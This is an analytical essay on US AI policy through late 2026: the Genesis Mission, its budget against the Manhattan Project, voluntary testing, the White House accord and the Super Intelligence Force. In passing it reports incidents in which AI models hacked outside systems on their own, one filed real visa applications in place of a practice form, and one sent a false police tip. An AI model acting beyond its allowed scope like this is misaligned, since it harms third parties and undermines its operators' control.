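Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy, which carries out most of the work, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

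The order mainly creates the American Science and Security Platform, which is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific datasets and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train "domain-specific foundation models" (large models for particular fields, such as materials science or biology) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment.

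The order gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges
- 90 days to identify the available computing resources
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models and plan how to add more
- 240 days to review which laboratories could run experiments under AI direction
- 270 days, or August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge
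- one year to send the president a first report on progress

Companies take part as partners. The order requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, settle who owns inventions, protect trade secrets and vet outside users. It gives him no authority over what AI companies train or sell. It also makes the work depend on money from Congress. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* pointed out that Trump set no defined budget and that federal agencies had suffered massive cuts to research funding.

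In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform, as reported in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). On July 22, 2026, it chose 278 research projects from what it called the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. MeriTalk put the available research funding at $293 million, or about $1 million per project on average. The department cautioned that selection opened negotiations but did not commit it to pay.

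The larger figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which describes "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies. The White House does not say how many years this covers or how much is new money. Agencies are also contributing datasets and research facilities, so the total may not be comparable to a budget.

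Neither the order nor the July announcements include a plan to train a general-purpose frontier model, and Trump does not mention AGI in the order. The 18 challenges the White House listed in July range from childhood cancer to the electricity grid. The microelectronics challenge calls for "pairing frontier AI" with data from chip factories, which means using frontier models rather than building them. The Energy Department says research teams will get advanced models "through industry partners". The frontier labs are therefore suppliers to Genesis and remain free to develop their next models as they like.

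A defender of Aschenbrenner could still see Genesis as a foundation for The Project. The national laboratories, including Los Alamos, have secure sites, experience with classified work and staff who know how to run very large computers. The order also requires the platform to support large-scale model training. If a president later decided to build AGI, the laboratories would be natural places to start. But the president would need to give them a new goal, far more chips and some claim on the frontier AI labs' researchers, which are most of what distinguishes The Project from ordinary science funding.

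### How the plans compare

| | The Project | USCC proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence before China | AGI before China | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who builds | The leading labs, merged or under close contract | AI, cloud and data-centre companies under contract | National laboratories, universities and companies, using models from industry |
| Who pays | Congress appropriates trillions | Congress; no sum given | More than 15 agencies, subject to appropriations |
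| Who commands | The national security state | Left to the executive branch | The energy secretary, with general leadership from the president's science adviser |
| Secrecy | Core team at a secure site | Not specified | Largely public, with vetting and protected data |
| Scale | A trillion-dollar cluster | Whatever US leadership in AGI requires | More than $5 billion in commitments |

The commission shared Aschenbrenner's goal but did not say whether the government would direct the work, the question that matters most to his forecast. Its proposal could have become The Project if Congress had funded it and the contracts had given officials control over the labs' best models. Genesis has a clear chain of command, but its officials direct scientific research and do not control frontier development. It looks more like a modest version of what Chessen and Martell wanted, since it is open and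 spread across civilian uses.

A prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, turns Aschenbrenner's description into stricter tests. To qualify, a project must move at least 200 core researchers to a secure location, be primarily a national security project and spend a trillion dollars on computing. Genesis fails all of them. Only four of its 18 listed challenges are mainly about weapons or foreign threats, although one of those would use AI agents to speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapon components.

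### What a Manhattan Project would cost now

Chessen and Martell put the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4% of US GDP a year each, which they equate to $100 billion today. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use the same share for the Manhattan Project's peak but get $122 billion. Their figure implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which is closer to the current size of the US economy. They put Apollo's peak at 0.8%, probably because they count all of NASA's budget.

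| | Amount | Share of a $30.5 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding for the first Genesis projects | $293 million | 0.001% |
| All Genesis commitments, if spent in one year | $5 billion | 0.016% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| US spending on AI hardware, as Berg and Ho projected it | $230 billion a year | 0.75% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |

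Even if agencies spent all the Genesis commitments in a single year, the programme would be about one twenty-fourth the size of the Manhattan Project at its peak. Aschenbrenner's forecast AGI project would be larger than either historical programme, since a trillion-dollar cluster built over three years would cost about $333 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP.

Private companies have already passed the Manhattan Project's share. Berg and Ho's $230 billion is a mid-2025 projection for hardware alone. The New Yorker profile of Aschenbrenner compares total spending on AI infrastructure with the US defence budget, which is around $900 billion, or more than seven times the Manhattan figure. In 1942 only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb. Investors have already bought most of the equipment for frontier AI, so Washington could take charge of the field without spending on that scale. The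 small Genesis budget therefore doesn't by itself show that the government is far from The Project, and the lack of any control over the labs is much better evidence of that.

Berg and Ho mainly ask how large a model a national project could train. They imagine a project started by the government that pools the private sector's computing power and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They estimate it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times the largest run they knew of in mid-2025.

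They reach this figure in two ways. The first assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware that performs 30% more computation per dollar each year. That would buy as much computing power as roughly $780 billion would at 2025 prices. Running all of it for 100 days, at 40% of its theoretical speed and with the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI training tolerates, gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second assumes that Nvidia's sales continue to grow on trend and that the project gets most of the American share. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in the same 100 days.

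The project's electricity needs seemed manageable. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

Berg and Ho found that the money in their scenario roughly matched what companies were likely to spend on chips anyway. Most of the gain comes from using the chips together on one model. They estimate that pooling existing resources, with little other help, would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year, and the full project by about two. Pooling is therefore a practical reason for Aschenbrenner's merger, separate from his arguments about security and command. They also calculate that a data centre of the size he expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times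 larger than he had estimated.

They do not predict that a national project will happen, and they list reasons why the one they describe might fall short. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them. A sudden rush of demand would raise prices. Developers also need time to run smaller experiments before they risk a huge training run, and more money cannot remove all of that delay. Their date has also become harder to meet, because they assumed three years of heavy investment and no project had begun by December 2026. A government that started in 2027 would have to rely mainly on chips that companies already owned and were using to serve customers.

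## What the US government had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, most of the shocks that Aschenbrenner expected to alarm Washington had happened in some form. The government responded by asking AI companies for audits, accident reports and early access to their models. The companies still decide what to train and when to release it, and no public measure lets an official overrule them.

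### The shocks

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of revenue and capability have held up well. He expected AI to bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts $100 billion in annualized revenue by July for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, though that figure projects recent sales over a full year and the two companies had not yet earned that much. The evaluation group METR reported in November that public models could succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Company valuations are still well below the $10 trillion that Aschenbrenner expected some companies to reach. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to just over $2 trillion, and OpenAI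 was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The frightening demonstrations that Aschenbrenner predicted also occurred. OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems in 2026, and Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months earlier. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August OpenAI explained how its autonomous agents had coordinated during one incident, which involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The incident is close to one of Aschenbrenner's examples, a model that hacks critical systems on its own, although Hugging Face is much less critical than a power grid.

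Other incidents were more embarrassing than frightening. Anthropic told a test model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not notice until late September, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

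Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI agents, though it found that the methods were old and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. On December 5 the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. These findings may make leaving the labs alone harder to justify than any earlier event did, because making and breaking codes is the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), and two private companies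 found the weaknesses with their own models. It is too early to tell whether officials will treat the announcement differently from the earlier shocks.

In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. To distil a model, a company collects its answers to a very large number of questions and trains its own model on them, without needing to break into the lab or copy the weights. The accusation is therefore weaker evidence of spying than what Aschenbrenner had in mind, which was the discovery that China had infiltrated the labs. It also does little to support his case for a secure site, since guards and vetted staff cannot stop a customer from asking questions. To prevent distillation, the government would have to restrict who can use the best models.

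### Testing and early access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, acted first. In May it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. Microsoft signed with Britain's AI Security Institute on the same day, on deliberately broader terms than the American ones. CAISI can report its test results to a company, but the company decides how to respond.

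Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard objections from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before release. The version he signed on June 2 asks for about a month (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*).

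Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the government runs classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners
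- work with the government to choose which partners get early access

Trump also stated in the order that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. His binding instructions were to his own officials, who had to, for example, strengthen federal networks and form a clearinghouse with industry volunteers to find and fix software flaws. He told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it is unclear how it would apply to a lab whose model broke into a system without instructions.

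The testing window has two gaps that matter for Aschenbrenner's scenario. The threshold depends on hacking skill, so skill at AI research alone would not bring a model under it. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, and a lab that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one would have no release date. Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to start this way.

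Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4 to settle the details. The administration finalized the framework that month, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026), but had still not published it on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A coalition of advocates had written to Trump the day before, arguing in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) that the framework had to be public and that officials should develop it transparently.

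The secrecy leaves some doubt about what the labs have promised. They may have privately agreed to delay a model if the NSA asks. But the order gives the agency no legal means to enforce such an agreement, so a lab could take part in the tests, receive worrying results and release the model anyway.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump gathered the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign.

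The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". These appear to be internal controls, internal audits, outside audits, and oversight by the company's board, based on Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). All four could exist without any government employees. If an outside auditor found that a model was dangerous, the board would decide whether to stop it.

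Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. The participants already disagreed about what they had agreed to. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if that settled the matter, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

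Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now use "super intelligence agents" to mean systems that companies already sell, so a reader could easily mistake routine guidance for evidence that the government expects machines far smarter than people. CAISI appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name the NSA (2026) uses in an October press release.

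Five days after the accord, on October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and shares the leadership with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the Force would coordinate federal efforts to lead in a technology he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*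 (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's visa applications prompted the leaders' first public act, a warning to companies to disclose incidents immediately. The leaders added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but did not name a penalty.

The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. That gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the deadline is February 12, 2027. Michael will build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will lead a working group on the accord. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity and biosecurity,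 and on how to keep models under control. According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules. No report had appeared by early December.

The next day the NSA and two civilian agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). The agencies recommend that companies keep logs that nobody can alter and, after an incident, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and so compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Companies have a channel for reporting both incidents and near-misses.

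This could become the early-warning system that Hastings-Woodhouse wanted for a centralized project, but spread across private companies. However, Hoefer points out that a prosecutor may also learn from an honest report exactly what a company knew and when. As long as reporting is voluntary, companies have a good reason to leave out the most useful parts.

The newest federal body is a separate Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department. Its job is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors have power over people who break the law, but not over which models a lab trains.

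### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The government came closest to commanding a lab in February 2026. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the military under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 26, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its restrictions. He said the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

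Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to apply the supply-chain label, which would discourage other military contractors from working with the company. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

A defender of Aschenbrenner could cite this episode in his favor. Officials had clearly considered using the Defense Production Act against a frontier lab, and they were willing to try to damage one that defied them. His quotation marks around "voluntarily" seem apt, because every company at the White House meeting in September had seen what happened to Anthropic.

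But the dispute was over how the military could use existing models. Hegseth did not ask to direct Anthropic's research or approve its releases. When the company refused his terms, the government's main response was to stop buying from it, the opposite of bringing it into a national project. Anthropic kept training frontier models and selling them to other customers, so by the Boeing test it was a supplier that had lost a contract.

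### Is a government project forming?

Pippa Malmgren, an economist who advised President George W. Bush, sums up one reading of these events in the title of her essay *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*. The best evidence for that reading is that national security officials are in charge. An intelligence chief chairs the main task force, a Pentagon official is building the reporting system, and the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models need attention. Aschenbrenner expected these same institutions to run The Project.

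On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and make Americans partners in the revolution, which he thought "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, though Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The idea was still under discussion on November 1, when Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, criticized it as a way to concentrate power in Washington. Whether it would do that depends on the terms, since a fund that only collected dividends would have no more say over training than any other small shareholder.

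Basu, writing for Axios, by contrast sees the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official answer to the safety failures. He sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". His reading fits the evidence better. Trump had a stronger order ready in May and weakened it after the industry objected. He then ruled out using the order to create a licensing system, and when models began breaking into other people's computers, he asked the companies to audit themselves. Apart from the February threat, officials mostly declined the many chances they had in 2026 to claim authority over the labs.

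Aschenbrenner would not be surprised by a slow start. The uranium committee first met in October 1939, and the full-scale bomb effort began 26 months later. If the Super Intelligence Force, which began in October 2026, kept to the same timetable, a crash programme would start in December 2028, the last month of his window. But the comparison is flawed because the uranium committee explored whether the government should build something nobody else was building. The Force was created to coordinate policy on technology that private companies already make, and it has no research programme that could grow into a national laboratory.

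The February deadline will provide evidence about the forecast, but a tougher policy would not necessarily support it. If the Force recommended mandatory audits and Congress agreed, the government would be regulating the labs, an approach Aschenbrenner dismissed as too slow. A rule that let officials decide which frontier models a company may train, or who may have them, would be much stronger evidence for the forecast.

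### The eight parts

In the verdicts below, "not yet due" means that the step has not happened but could still happen by the end of 2028. Government command has the same deadline, but its verdict is a firmer "not met" because officials repeatedly considered their relationship with the labs in 2026 and left the decisions with the companies. The prediction market mentioned earlier has stricter criteria than this table, and nothing the government did in 2026 would come close to meeting them.

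| Part | Record by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warning event | Models hacked outside systems on their own; AI found weaknesses in internet cryptography; no public proof that China stole weights | Met |
| Expert and official consensus | Officials treat AI as a matter of national security, but have not agreed that AGI is close or that it requires a government project | Partly met |
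| Merger of the leading labs | Six companies signed a common accord and remain competitors | Not yet due |
| Trillions from Congress | No appropriation for AGI; the Genesis Mission has about $5 billion in commitments for scientific research | Not yet due |
| Secure site | No public sign of one | Not yet due |
| Government in the chain of command | Early access, tests and incident reports, nearly all voluntary; companies decide on training and release | Not met |
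| Allied coalition | Britain tests some of the same models under its own agreements, with no joint project | Not yet due |
| Date | The window runs from late 2026 to the end of 2028 | Not yet due |

The verdict on consensus is the most debatable. Trump says AI will outdo the Industrial Revolution, and Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so neither government nor industry is treating AI as a fringe topic. But the officials who signed up the labs in September were celebrating, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a "somber" Washington. Amodei, the most prominent executive asking the government to do more, wanted to slow frontier development.
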